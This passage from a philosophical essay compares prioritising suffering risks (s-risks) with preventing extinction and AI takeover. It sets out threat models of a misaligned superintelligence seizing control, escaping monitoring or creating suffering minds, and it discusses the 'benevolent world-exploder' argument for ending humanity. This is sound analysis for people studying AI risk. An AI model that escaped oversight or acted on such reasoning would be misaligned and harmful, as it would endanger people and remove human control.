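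On this softer view, a person may accept a happy future that contains some misery, but is not required to bring it about. A million happy lives for each miserable one would then do much to justify the future as a whole. A person could permissibly give first priority to either reducing s-risks or preventing extinction.

On other views, each additional happy life is good but adds less value than the one before, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the one before. DiGiovanni describes such views as commonly held. Suppose that n happy lives have a total value of C × n/(C + n), which levels off at C as n grows, and that C is the value 10 trillion happy lives would have if each counted in full. At today's population of eight billion, happy lives count for more than 99.9% of their full value, so for decisions about people on Earth this view is almost the same as equal weighting.

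The two views differ on a cosmic scale. Suppose there are a million happy lives for each miserable one. On the leveling-off view, the future is good until it contains about 10¹⁹ happy lives. At that point, the roughly 10 trillion miserable lives cancel all the value that happy lives can ever add, and any larger future with the same ratio is worse than an empty one. A high ratio therefore helps less and less as the future grows, so someone can prioritize s-risks even if they would never call suffering more important than happiness in everyday life.

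A standard objection is that the value of creating a happy person would then depend on how many happy people have lived elsewhere. To know whether a new colony was worth founding, we might have to know how many happy aliens had lived in distant galaxies, and that number seems irrelevant.

The Asymmetry also faces an objection based on extinction. If creating happy people has no value in itself, little would seem to be lost if the last generation lived well and chose to have no children. Knutsson considers a group whose language and area of nature will survive only if its members have children. The outcome with children may seem better, but Knutsson thinks this is weak evidence against the Asymmetry, because we may be responding to the loss of the language or the landscape. The reply is fair, but a person who values languages and landscapes for their own sake has a reason to prevent extinction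 that is separate from the number of happy and miserable lives.

The Asymmetry can be defended without a suffering focus, but its effects are similar to those of a suffering-focused view. Frick's argument concerns what we owe to the people we create, and it doesn't imply that suffering outweighs happiness within a life. Gloor still classes views of this kind as downside-focused. For lives that have not begun, the Asymmetry works much like an extremely high exchange rate between happiness and suffering, and so do views with diminishing value once the population is large enough. Both kinds of view widen the audience for s-risk work, but they do little to persuade someone who thinks a new happy life is as good as a new miserable one is bad, wherever and whenever it begins.

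### Duties and complaints

People who care more about fairness than about totals can ask who would have grounds to object to a choice. *Population ethics without axiology* distinguishes minimal morality, which Gloor sums up as "don't be a jerk", from ambitious morality, which is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing they can.

Gloor imagines a court in which possible people address those who might create them. A complaint is an objection that a fair-minded creator cannot defensibly ignore, even one with no particular wish to help anyone. An appeal is a request to someone who already wants to help. A mind that regrets being born can complain, and so can a mind destined for constant misery, even if its makers gave it a strong preference for existing. But if a happy person is never created, no one exists to complain, so minimal morality contains a weak version of the Asymmetry.

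This gives AI developers a duty that doesn't depend on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. A company that created digital workers without checking whether they suffer could hardly justify that to the ones that did. DiGiovanni describes a similar responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for beings whom the benefits would not compensate.

It is harder to show that such a duty should be the first priority. People alive today have a very strong complaint against being killed by an AI, and Gloor holds that minimal morality forbids causing human extinction to prevent a slight discomfort. Minimal morality also requires little of people who are not creating anyone. Under it, a developer can be obliged not to build a suffering mind without a bystander being obliged to spend a career preventing others from building one.

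A further difficulty is that some theories of this kind compare complaints one at a time and give priority to the strongest. One person in torment today then has as strong a complaint as any of 10²⁵ future victims, and a more certain one. The number of victims doesn't affect that comparison, so such a theory gives no reason to prioritize s-risks over present-day torture or the worst diseases. S-risks come first only if equally serious complaints can be added together, which brings back some of the counting that these theories were meant to avoid.

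Gloor allows exceptions to the rules about complaints. Creators can justify their choice if they acted on a defensible view of what is best for possible people, and possible people want different things. In Gloor's example, one wants the greatest chance of a good life and accepts some risk of a bad one, while another wants above all to avoid a bad life. If a new being were a million times more likely to be happy than miserable, its creators could plausibly say that they had sided with the first. Someone who thinks that only a benefit to the victim can answer the victim's complaint would reject this defense however good the odds.

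Ambitious morality leaves more room for putting s-risks first. Gloor considers it equally defensible to focus on existing people, to create happy lives, or to avoid creating miserable ones. A person may therefore devote themselves to preventing miserable lives. But by the same reasoning, someone who works for a large and happy future is not making a mistake.

### If good futures need more to go right

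DiGiovanni gives another reason to think that preventing suffering is easier than creating a wonderful future. A utopian future may require many conditions to hold at once, while a massive increase in suffering requires few. Althaus and Gloor compare creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, and they think avoiding whole classes of bad outcomes could be easier.

Suppose a great future needs ten things, including freedom, friendship, variety and minds that really feel the happiness they report. If each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If missing any of them destroys nearly all the value, someone who expected 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering should expect about 11 instead. At an exchange rate of 1, the advantage that s-risk work needs falls from a factor of 110 to 11.

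The chances are probably not independent, though. A wise civilization with well-aligned AI might meet all ten conditions, and a careless one might miss most of them. If the conditions were always either all met or all missed, the chance of a great future would be 80%. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that most intelligent agents have an incentive to shape the future toward goals other than suffering, which is a general reason to think s-risks are very improbable.

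A failed utopia also doesn't have to involve great suffering. A universe full of automated factories with nobody in them has none of what made the future worth hoping for, but it contains no suffering. The argument shows that great happiness is less likely than it seemed, but by itself it gives little indication of how much suffering to expect.

The argument also depends on what counts as valuable. For someone who cares only about pleasure and pain and weighs them equally, simple pleasure is as good as simple pain is bad. Neither is obviously harder to produce, and an AI that created suffering subroutines by accident might create happy ones too. Althaus and Gloor accept this symmetry but reply that people highly value only a small part of what is possible. They give the example of a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance from random matter. Many people would not care much whether such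 a mind had a few seconds of intense happiness, because it would be unconnected to any actual life.

If the same people would be appalled by a few seconds of agony in a Boltzmann brain, they already treat happiness and suffering differently. The argument from many conditions therefore appeals most to people who think happiness needs the right setting to be worth much but suffering is bad in any setting. It gives them a reason to put some effort into s-risks, and to put s-risks first if they also expect many of the failed futures to contain great suffering.

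It has more force when combined with neglect. If 50 people work on s-risks and we expect 11 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, the next researcher should join them if more than about 540 people are working against extinction. With 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, that threshold would be about 5,500. Someone who started from a ratio of a million to one would still expect about 107,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and about six million people would have to be working against extinction before the next researcher should choose s-risks.

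## The case for staying with extinction and loss of control

Much of the disagreement so far depends on how much happiness to expect for each unit of suffering if humanity survives. People who work against extinction usually expect much more happiness, for reasons beyond general optimism.

### Why the future might be good

In 2013 Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that most of the future's value will come from people who set out to create it. Self-interested people might bargain for a world that is good for them, but they have little reason to create many new people or to make sure those people are happy. Christiano thought that altruists would produce most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources.

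One worry is that competition will have eliminated the altruists by then. Christiano replied that selection favors patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. People who care only about the near future lose influence over time. Human history looks different partly because parents can't reliably pass on their values to their children, and machine minds may not have that limitation.

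In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a longer case. They first imagined humanity as we know it spreading through space along with its farm animals and wildlife. In their model, whether this future was good depended on how much small animals count. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gave much more weight to the many small animals that die young and painfully.

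They put more trust in an argument about what powerful future agents will want. Those agents might value what we would value after careful reflection, things we are neutral about, or exactly what we find terrible. The last seems unlikely because it is a small part of a vast range of possible preferences. In one estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite.

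However, people can cause great suffering without wanting to, as they do through factory farming. Future agents might similarly create digital minds as tools, in far greater numbers than their own, without caring how those minds fare.

In a rough calculation, the balance of happiness and suffering depends heavily on such side effects. Suppose altruists spend 1% of all resources on creating happiness and produce 1 unit of it, while sadists spend a fortieth as much on creating suffering and produce 0.025 units. Everyone else uses the remaining 99% for unrelated purposes. If those purposes cause suffering at a thousandth of the rate that deliberate effort would, they add about 0.1 units, and the future contains eight times as much happiness as suffering. At a hundredth of the rate, they add about 1 unit, and the two are nearly equal. We don't know which rate is closer to the truth, or whether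 the tools would suffer at all, because we have experience only of minds that evolved. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern for the tools could greatly reduce any suffering. They conclude that settling space is good in expectation on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that patience does not imply kindness, since an AI devoted to making paperclips could be very patient, and so could a dictator who expected to live for millions of years. Moral progress also does not rule out new kinds of harm. Someone in 1921 who relied on it to predict that humans would not cause much more suffering over the next century would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. Any civilization that survives and spreads will probably be biased toward approving of survival and spreading. Its members might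 reflect at length, endorse their way of life and still be wrong about whether it is worth the suffering it involves.

The optimists' case is also weaker if a great future requires many more conditions to be met than great suffering does, as DiGiovanni argues. If a unit of value takes ten times as many resources to create as a unit of suffering, the altruists in the calculation above produce only 0.1 units of value, and suffering slightly exceeds value even at the lower rate of side effects.

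In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill also doubt that people will come to agree on what is good. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, but these things are useful for almost any goal. We can therefore infer little from this agreement about what people would do with a galaxy's worth of resources once their own needs were met.

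Even a pessimist about humanity might want it to survive if, as in Tomasik's example, others would settle space in our place and do it worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think their values would probably be further from ours. DiGiovanni calculates that if the chance of others coming is p, their settlement must be more than 1/p times as bad as ours for a pessimist to prefer ours, so at a 25% chance it must be more than four times as bad. The others would also reach less of the universe because they would start later.

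Humans might also relieve suffering that would exist without them. DiGiovanni considers the chance to help wild animals one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive. But even a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife to a million Earth-like planets would add, in expectation, one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate using the 40-to-1 ratio concerned suffering elsewhere in the universe that humans might discover and relieve. DiGiovanni considers 10 to 1 the highest defensible ratio, at which humans would be expected to cause more suffering than they relieve.

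Most of these replies are reasons for uncertainty. They make a million-to-one ratio of happiness to suffering hard to believe, but they don't show that suffering will outweigh happiness. DiGiovanni claims only that the value of preventing extinction is not robustly positive. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can accept much of this and still think the future is worth protecting.

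### Leaving the decision to survivors

If we can't tell whether a vast future would be good, we could leave the question to people who know more. Survivors could study it for centuries and still decide not to settle space, while extinction would remove the choice forever. This is the argument from option value, the value of keeping choices open. According to Gloor, some people think this argument makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone who gives only a 1 to 20 percent probability to moral views that favor creating a large, happy civilization.

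Brauner and Grosse-Holz support work against extinction but consider its option value small. To use the option well, our descendants would need better values or better knowledge than we have. They would also have to act on their conclusions despite strong economic incentives, and coordinate well enough to stop every group that still wanted to settle space. People who could do all this would probably have settled space humanely in the first place. Indifferent or malicious agents would probably control the worst futures, and they would not use the option.

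For example, suppose compassionate and careful people control half of the futures in which humanity survives. In a tenth of those, settling space would do 20 units of harm, so they call it off. The option is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 20, or 1 unit. In the other half, nobody careful is in charge, and a tenth of those futures involve 500 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 500, or 25 units, and the option does nothing to reduce it.

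Gloor makes the same criticism, that relying on option value ensures that people will act on concern about suffering only where it is least needed. As *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* puts it, if we are on track to create s-risks, "things are not going right". There is also a selection effect, which MacAskill credits to the economist Philip Trammell. A world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than average to be badly coordinated, so its survivors are less likely to reflect carefully.

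Gloor still gives option value some weight, since later generations may discover that we were wrong about which dangers are greatest. People who work on AI risk can also use the criticism to support their work. If the worst futures are those in which reflective people have lost control, then keeping them in control is a way to prevent those futures. Option value is therefore a weak argument for disaster shelters, which only help people survive, but a stronger one for preventing an AI takeover.

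### Work that reduces both risks

Gloor, who is mainly concerned with suffering, distinguishes AI from other causes of extinction. A nuclear war or engineered pandemic would set technology back, perhaps permanently. A superintelligent AI that took over would keep advancing technology, and would probably settle space to gather resources for whatever goal it had. If it was indifferent to suffering, it would create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful, for instance as workers or in simulations of evolution.

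Alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could prevent much of this. An AI that cared about suffering might run fewer or less detailed simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happy most of the time.

Gloor therefore judged alignment work probably positive even for people who mainly want to prevent bad futures. Gloor expected it to be strongly positive for them if researchers paid special attention to the worst outcomes, but otherwise only roughly neutral or slightly positive, mainly because an AI with almost the right goals might do more harm than one with unrelated goals. Promising approaches included AI systems that let people correct them, and limited systems that would stabilize the world and give people more time before anyone tried to specify human values in full.

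Gloor was less favorable to work on nuclear war and pandemics. Gloor estimated that civilization would probably recover from 80 to 93 percent of such large catastrophes, so preventing all of them would make space settlement 10 to 20 percent more likely. Gloor tentatively thought that the benefits of a more stable world did not outweigh the added risk of suffering. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, gives more weight to those benefits. Rozendal argues that preventing extinction could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same work prevents smaller catastrophes that would make the future worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the long-term benefit of preventing such catastrophes at about half that of preventing extinction, but they exclude misaligned AI from this estimate because they think it is more likely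 to kill everyone than to leave survivors who rebuild.

How much preventing AI takeover would also prevent suffering depends on what the AI would do afterwards. DiGiovanni very tentatively suggests that a misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would if they settled space. That would matter only to people who give suffering very great weight. If a human future has 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and an AI future has no happiness and 0.9 units of suffering, the human future is better for anyone who gives a unit of suffering less than 1,000 times the weight of a unit of happiness.

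People with very different values can therefore agree that preventing a takeover is good, but they may not agree that it should come first. Only some of the AI work that 80,000 Hours recommends seems directly relevant to s-risks. Research aimed at s-risks often concerns how AI systems interact with each other, and how to keep design mistakes from having extremely bad results. Better monitoring, for instance, might stop an AI from escaping its developers' control but do nothing to prevent two obedient AIs from carrying out threats on behalf of rival states. People who mainly want to prevent extinction can welcome the reduction in s-risks as a side benefit, but those who mainly want to prevent suffering will want to know which projects reduce suffering most.

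### If a takeover could happen within years

Christiano has become much more worried about whether humans will keep control. In November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto organized by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge as humans are today, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. The risk would be lower if governments intervened, but still exceptionally high.

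Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. This is a different estimate from the takeover risk, because such an AI might have the power to take over without using it.

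Others expect longer timelines. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin that the median estimate for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, but that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord added that uncertainty doesn't justify picking a convenient timeline, and that governments should prepare for both early and late arrival.

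If Christiano is right, the case for preventing a takeover first is strong. A takeover could kill billions of people now alive, and it would end human efforts to improve the future, including efforts to reduce suffering. Some s-risk work can wait, because if humans stay in control, they will have time to decide, for example, how to treat animals on other planets.

But s-risks that a takeover would bring about are just as urgent. If an AI could take over in three years, people who want to influence how it would treat the minds it creates have the same three years. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50% and one takeover in 50 leads to astronomical suffering, so the overall chance of such suffering is 1%. Halving the share of takeovers that lead to it, to one in 100, would reduce the overall chance to 0.5%. Getting the same reduction by preventing takeovers would require cutting the chance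 of a takeover from 50% to 25%. But preventing takeovers would also save many lives, and it may be very hard to influence an AI that people have failed to control.

Short timelines could also make it harder for the two groups to cooperate. Gloor expected them to favor many of the same approaches, such as making AI correctable and buying time, as long as there was no strong time pressure. With only a few years left, one group might accept an incomplete alignment method for the sake of a good future, while the other worried more about how the method could fail. A slowdown would help both groups. In the Patel interview, Christiano argued that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

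Urgency is therefore a good reason to prioritize work on AI over projects that take several generations, such as changing attitudes toward digital minds. It is a weaker reason to prioritize extinction work over s-risk work on the same AI systems.

### Surviving and flourishing

Someone can agree that survival is not enough without putting the worst outcomes first. This is MacAskill's position in *Better Futures*, an essay series published in 2025 by the research organization Forethought. In the model that Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) sets out, the expected value of the future is roughly

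S × F.

S is the probability that we avoid losing nearly all of the future's value this century, for example through extinction or an AI takeover. F is the expected value of the future if we do, measured as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F. On these figures, raising F to 100% would gain 72% of the best feasible future's value, 36 times the 2% gained by raising S to 100%. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as making survival certain, since 0.8 × 0.125 equals 1 × 0.1. If S were 99% and F were 1%, the ratio between the possible gains from flourishing and survival would be almost 10,000.

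F might be so low because few possible futures are near-best, meaning that they have at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to an island that a ship's crew is trying to reach. The crew may succeed because the island is large and close, because they navigate well, or because some of them get there in smaller boats. Forethought's essays argue that the island is small and that people probably won't steer toward it by default. A society without today's obvious injustices might look like a utopia to us and still achieve only a small part of what is possible. Proposed remedies include preventing anyone from using advanced AI to seize permanent power, making early decisions about space explicitly temporary, and working out what rights AI systems should have.

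In this model, s-risks reduce F. MacAskill accepts that they might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how easy they are to reduce, and he doesn't present the series as an alternative to working on them. In draft work, he estimated that, given uncertainty about ethics, bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. But he suspects that improving good futures is generally the higher priority, because missed opportunities for good will probably be more common than great harms, and s-risks are hard to reduce.

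For example, consider a future that contains 20 of a possible 100 units of good and 1 unit of suffering. If suffering counts ten times as much as good, ending the suffering would add 10 units of value, and creating the missing good would add 80. The gains would be equal only if suffering counted 80 times as much. For someone within MacAskill's range, preventing suffering takes priority only if it is at least eight times as easy as creating the missing good, or if the future contains more suffering than this.

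Threats are one way the future could contain more suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people with different values could reach a great future by trading with one another, and discuss threats as an obstacle. Others could extort resources from a group that cares about suffering by threatening to create suffering minds. If 5% of a civilization's resources went to carrying out such threats, the other 95% went to creating good things equally efficiently, and suffering counted ten times as much as good, the future would be worth 0.95 − 0.5, or 45% of what it could have been. Someone who mainly wants a wonderful future therefore has good reason to support work on preventing threats, which is also a major concern of people who work on s-risks.

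The model also assigns an AI takeover roughly zero value, like extinction. If a takeover led to vast suffering, avoiding it would be worth more than S × F suggests.

The essays have persuaded some people to go further than MacAskill, who claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority. *The case for trying to make good futures better* (2026) argues that, at the margin, improving good futures is better than reducing existential risk, and its writer reports that the essays "pretty dramatically changed my mind" about the best thing to do. In 2026 the effective altruism movement's forum held a Better Futures Highlight Week and reposted Forethought's *Supplement* for it.

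Christiano's warning weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it. If the chance of survival is 50% instead of 80%, making survival certain would gain 0.5 × 0.1, or 5% of the best feasible value, and making surviving futures as good as possible would gain 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The advantage falls from a factor of 36 to a factor of 9. Survival should come first on these numbers only if preventing a takeover is much easier than improving what comes after it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought it was generally easier to prevent an event this century than to influence the distant future reliably in any other way, and MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving the future the strongest argument against the Better Futures view.

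## Whether concern about s-risks depends on concern about extinction

MacAskill asks people who already want humanity to survive to think about how good its future will be. Researchers who work on s-risks often similarly present astronomical suffering as the next worry for someone who fears extinction. But people can also come to worry about s-risks without ever having thought of human extinction as a great loss.

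### The worst existential risks

Daniel's 2017 talk is a clear example of the appeal to people who fear extinction. It starts from Bostrom's classification of risks by scope (how many individuals a risk affects) and severity (how badly it affects each one). A fatal car crash has small scope and high severity. Being tortured for life with no chance of escape has the same scope but is arguably more severe. Human extinction affects every future generation and removes everything of value.

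Daniel ranked s-risks above extinction in both scope and severity, because they threaten all sentient life in the universe and bring about things that are bad in themselves as well as removing what is good. His real-life example of such severity is factory farming, since many people think a chicken in a battery cage has a life so bad that it would be better not to create the chicken.

People can worry about extinction from AI without expecting artificial sentience, one of the two technologies that Daniel says could lead to s-risks. The other is superintelligent AI, which could kill everyone even if it felt nothing. This weakens Daniel's argument that s-risks require only technology that people worried about AI already expect, and that anyone who worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks therefore has the burden of proof. Without sentient machines, it is much harder to see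 where astronomical suffering would come from, unless someone spreads animals to a vast number of planets. Longtermists who expect most future happiness to belong to digital minds have already accepted artificial sentience, but other people who fear extinction may not have.

### Starting from animals

Tomasik came to the subject by another route. In *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*, he recalls growing up as an environmentalist who assumed that preserving wild habitats was good for the animals in them. In 2005 he read the philosopher Peter Singer's essays on animals, and then a book that mentioned insects might be sentient. The spiderwebs in his basement "began to take on a new, horrible significance". That October he wrote to Singer to ask whether a utilitarian would have to support destroying the rainforest if insects' short lives contained more misery than happiness.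 In 2007 he published an essay on whether suffering outweighs happiness in the wild.

In his 2011 essay on astronomical suffering, Tomasik extended this worry to space. He first describes humans spreading wild animals to other planets, then simulations that contain many copies of wild-animal life. He met Gloor in a Facebook group about wild-animal suffering. In 2013, Tomasik helped start the Foundational Research Institute, which Daniel represented in 2017 and which is now the Center on Long-Term Risk.

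Tomasik also drew on the study of existential risk. The 2011 essay begins with a scenario from Bostrom in which ruthless competitors displace beings with human values. But Tomasik's moral concern began with animal suffering, and it doesn't depend on whether happy lives are worth creating. Someone can think nothing is lost if the universe stays empty forever and still want to prevent it from filling with misery.

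So concern about s-risks does not depend on concern about extinction, even if many longtermists get to one through the other.

### Which objections apply to both

The two concerns still share some premises, so some objections count against both. The table separates two reasons for opposing extinction and gives a rough judgment of how serious each objection is.

| Objection | Preventing extinction for future generations | Preventing extinction for people now alive | Reducing s-risks |
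|---|---|---|---|
| Beings in the far future matter little | Great | None | Great |
| The chances involved are tiny | Moderate | Some | Great |
| Nobody can predict effects on the far future | Moderate | Little | Great |
| Machines may never be conscious | Moderate | None | Great |
| Creating happy people has no value | Great | None | None |

People who object to acting on tiny chances may mean the chance of the outcome or the chance that one person's work will affect it. If they mean the chance of the outcome, the objection is stronger against s-risks than against extinction risk. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, whereas 80,000 Hours thinks outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely.

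On the second reading, s-risk work and extinction work are much closer. Suppose a researcher's whole career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, this saves 8,000 people now alive, but it almost certainly doesn't affect whether humanity survives. Someone who ignores all chances that small has to reject this career as well as s-risk work. Anyone who thinks the career is worthwhile therefore can't dismiss s-risk work merely because one person is unlikely to change the outcome.

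Unpredictability most weakens the case for s-risk work, which requires judging which long-lasting societies will contain more suffering. It also weakens the longtermist case for survival, since survival is worth less if we can't tell whether the future will be good. It matters less for the case based on protecting people now alive, which requires looking only a few decades ahead.

The two concerns separate most clearly for people who doubt that creating happy people is good. According to the Asymmetry, we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy people just because they would be happy. Accepting this removes most of the longtermist case against extinction but leaves the s-risk case intact. To reject both cases on these grounds, someone would have to believe that creating a person is neither good nor bad for that person, however their life goes. This is hard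 to believe, because it implies that creating a being whose whole life is agony does not harm it.

Someone who opposes extinction only for the sake of people now alive does not have to be concerned about s-risks as well. At a 10% risk, AI would kill 800 million of them in expectation, and this figure doesn't depend on any view about digital minds, space settlement or how to weigh suffering against happiness. Such a person would care about an AI that kept people alive in torment, but that would involve at most eight billion victims, which is not an astronomical number. But they must also think it matters little whether AI fills space with suffering beings after everyone now alive has died.

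### Catastrophes that civilization survives

Since the two concerns are separate, they could justify opposite choices. If humans die out and leave no AI behind, they won't settle space or build machines that suffer. Gloor distinguishes s-risks "by action", in which our civilization causes the suffering, from s-risks "by omission", in which it fails to prevent suffering elsewhere. Gloor thinks s-risks by omission are less likely, because the universe looks empty. If so, someone who cares mainly about suffering has more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

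Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic would not necessarily increase suffering. If Gloor is right that civilization would recover from 80 to 93 percent of such catastrophes, most of them would delay space settlement rather than prevent it. A delay of centuries hardly matters when galaxies last for billions of years. It matters much more whether the rebuilt civilization would treat sentient beings worse than ours would.

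We can work out how much worse it would have to be. Suppose that our civilization will settle space unless a catastrophe stops it, and that it will cause S units of suffering. If the chance of recovery is c and a rebuilt civilization would cause T units, preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering when

c × T > S.

If the chance of recovery is 80%, the rebuilt civilization would have to cause over 25% more suffering than ours. If the chance is 93%, about 8% more would be enough.

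Gloor thinks, without much confidence, that things would be worse after a recovery, but a gap of 8 to 25 percent is small compared with our uncertainty about what either civilization would do in space. A person who cares only about suffering therefore has no firm reason either to oppose work on nuclear war or pandemics or to make it a priority.

Gloor is slightly more confident that a project would increase s-risks if its only effect were to make rebuilding after a collapse more likely. Real projects usually have other effects. For example, developing foods that people could produce after a disaster might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, or it might let survivors rebuild from a less desperate starting point, which could leave them with better values and a more stable world.

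### What an AI would do after a takeover

An AI takeover is different because the AI remains and may create suffering minds of its own. Tomasik thinks this could happen even if a superintelligence's only goal were to make paperclips, since it might experiment on sentient creatures or use sentient engineers and robots to build and run its factories. He doubts that an AI too limited to do these things could wipe out humanity.

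Call the suffering that the AI would cause S′. With H, S and r as in the earlier calculation, a project that raises the chance that humans stay in control by a is worth

a(H − rS + rS′).

If S′ equals S, the suffering terms again cancel, leaving aH at every exchange rate. The table gives the value of one percentage point (a = 0.01) when H is 100 and S is 1.

| Suffering after a takeover, S′ | Exchange rate 1 | Exchange rate 100 | Exchange rate 1,000 |
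|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 2 | 11 |

How much suffering the AI would cause hardly matters at an exchange rate of 1, but at 1,000 it determines whether preventing a takeover is very good or very bad. If the AI would cause twice as much suffering as humans, the people who care most about suffering have the strongest reason to prevent a takeover. The table assumes that the AI would create no happiness, and any it did create would have to be subtracted from H.

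Nobody knows whether S′ is larger or smaller than S. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no moral reason to avoid causing it, but humans might create far more sentient beings because they care about sentience. Tomasik expects some misaligned AIs to cause significantly more suffering than a well-aligned one and others to cause less.

*Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021) suggested that some AIs would kill everyone and then cause no astronomical suffering, because they would have no interest in consciousness and no rivals to fight. Safety work that prevented this kind of extinction could make s-risks more likely.

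Another forum user, who works on AI safety, compared developing AI to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that brings the peace and prosperity people want. Other parts of the board have terrible scores, because an AI whose goals are close to human ones, but not close enough, could create suffering minds. A dart that misses the board scores zero, as would an AI that fills the universe with unconscious objects. Better aim is dangerous only if developers would otherwise miss the board. The respondent thought they would hit it anyway, because everyone wants AI to do what they intend and the obvious methods are good enough to roughly achieve that. Better aim would then bring the dart closer to the bullseye.

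MichaelStJules was not persuaded that the danger ends once an AI's goals are close to human values. As they get closer, the AI might create more sentient beings and become a better target for threats from other AIs. The respondent agreed that trying to give an AI human values in full carries special dangers, such as a programming error that reverses a goal and makes the AI maximize suffering instead of minimizing it. But safety research can also lead people to decide against building such an AI, and the respondent thought that most technical safety work was harmless on any plausible view.

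Since 2021, developers have trained widely used AI systems on human preferences, which supports the guess that AI systems would have goals at least roughly related to human values. But this training doesn't show how close a superintelligence's goals would be to those values. This uncertainty favors Gloor's approach of keeping AI correctable and not yet trying to specify human values in full.

### The world destruction objection

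If human survival can have negative value, it might be right to end humanity on purpose. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, raised this problem for Karl Popper's proposal that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. According to negative utilitarianism, the view that our only duty is to minimize suffering, the ruler should use it. Smart calls this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and expects us to find the act wicked.

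The objection does not apply to everyone who puts s-risks first. In the earlier example with 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, a person with an exchange rate of 10 values survival at 90 units. That person may still work on s-risks because these risks are neglected or easier to reduce. But the objection is serious for views that give happiness no weight, since they imply that even a future with one mild headache is worse than no future at all.

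Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that classical utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize happiness minus suffering, has a parallel problem. It implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, even if the world were already a paradise without suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described such an argument in 1984, but according to Knutsson, academic writers have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to cite Smart's argument.

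In some cases the killing is right only under classical utilitarianism. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and its replacements would have 300 and 20. Replacement raises happiness minus suffering from 90 to 280, so it is right under classical utilitarianism. It is wrong under negative utilitarianism because it doubles suffering.

Classical utilitarians can reply that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson answers that negative utilitarians can say the same. If humans disappeared, wild animals that suffer would have more room, and another species might eventually evolve and settle space. Advanced AI is the technology most likely to cause human extinction, and also the one most likely to replace humans with a far larger number of sentient beings.

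Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent harm is generally less objectionable than killing to create happiness. We accept a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill a bystander, but we would not accept killing someone to make room for a happier person. This comparison helps less than it seems, because the police officer shoots an attacker, while the ruler's victims threaten nobody and most of them want to live.

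If Knutsson's comparative claim is right, the world destruction objection is no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill innocent people even for the best results can reject both theories.

### Trade instead of conflict

Suffering-focused writers also give practical reasons to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive and spread. Tomasik resisted this idea at first but came around after hearing arguments from the researcher Carl Shulman. One reason is to protect the reputation of suffering reduction. Tomasik notes that violence by a few people has damaged the animal movement's reputation, and he fears the same for suffering reduction. Most people already want to prevent suffering, but suffering reducers would lose much of that goodwill if the public came to see them as a threat.

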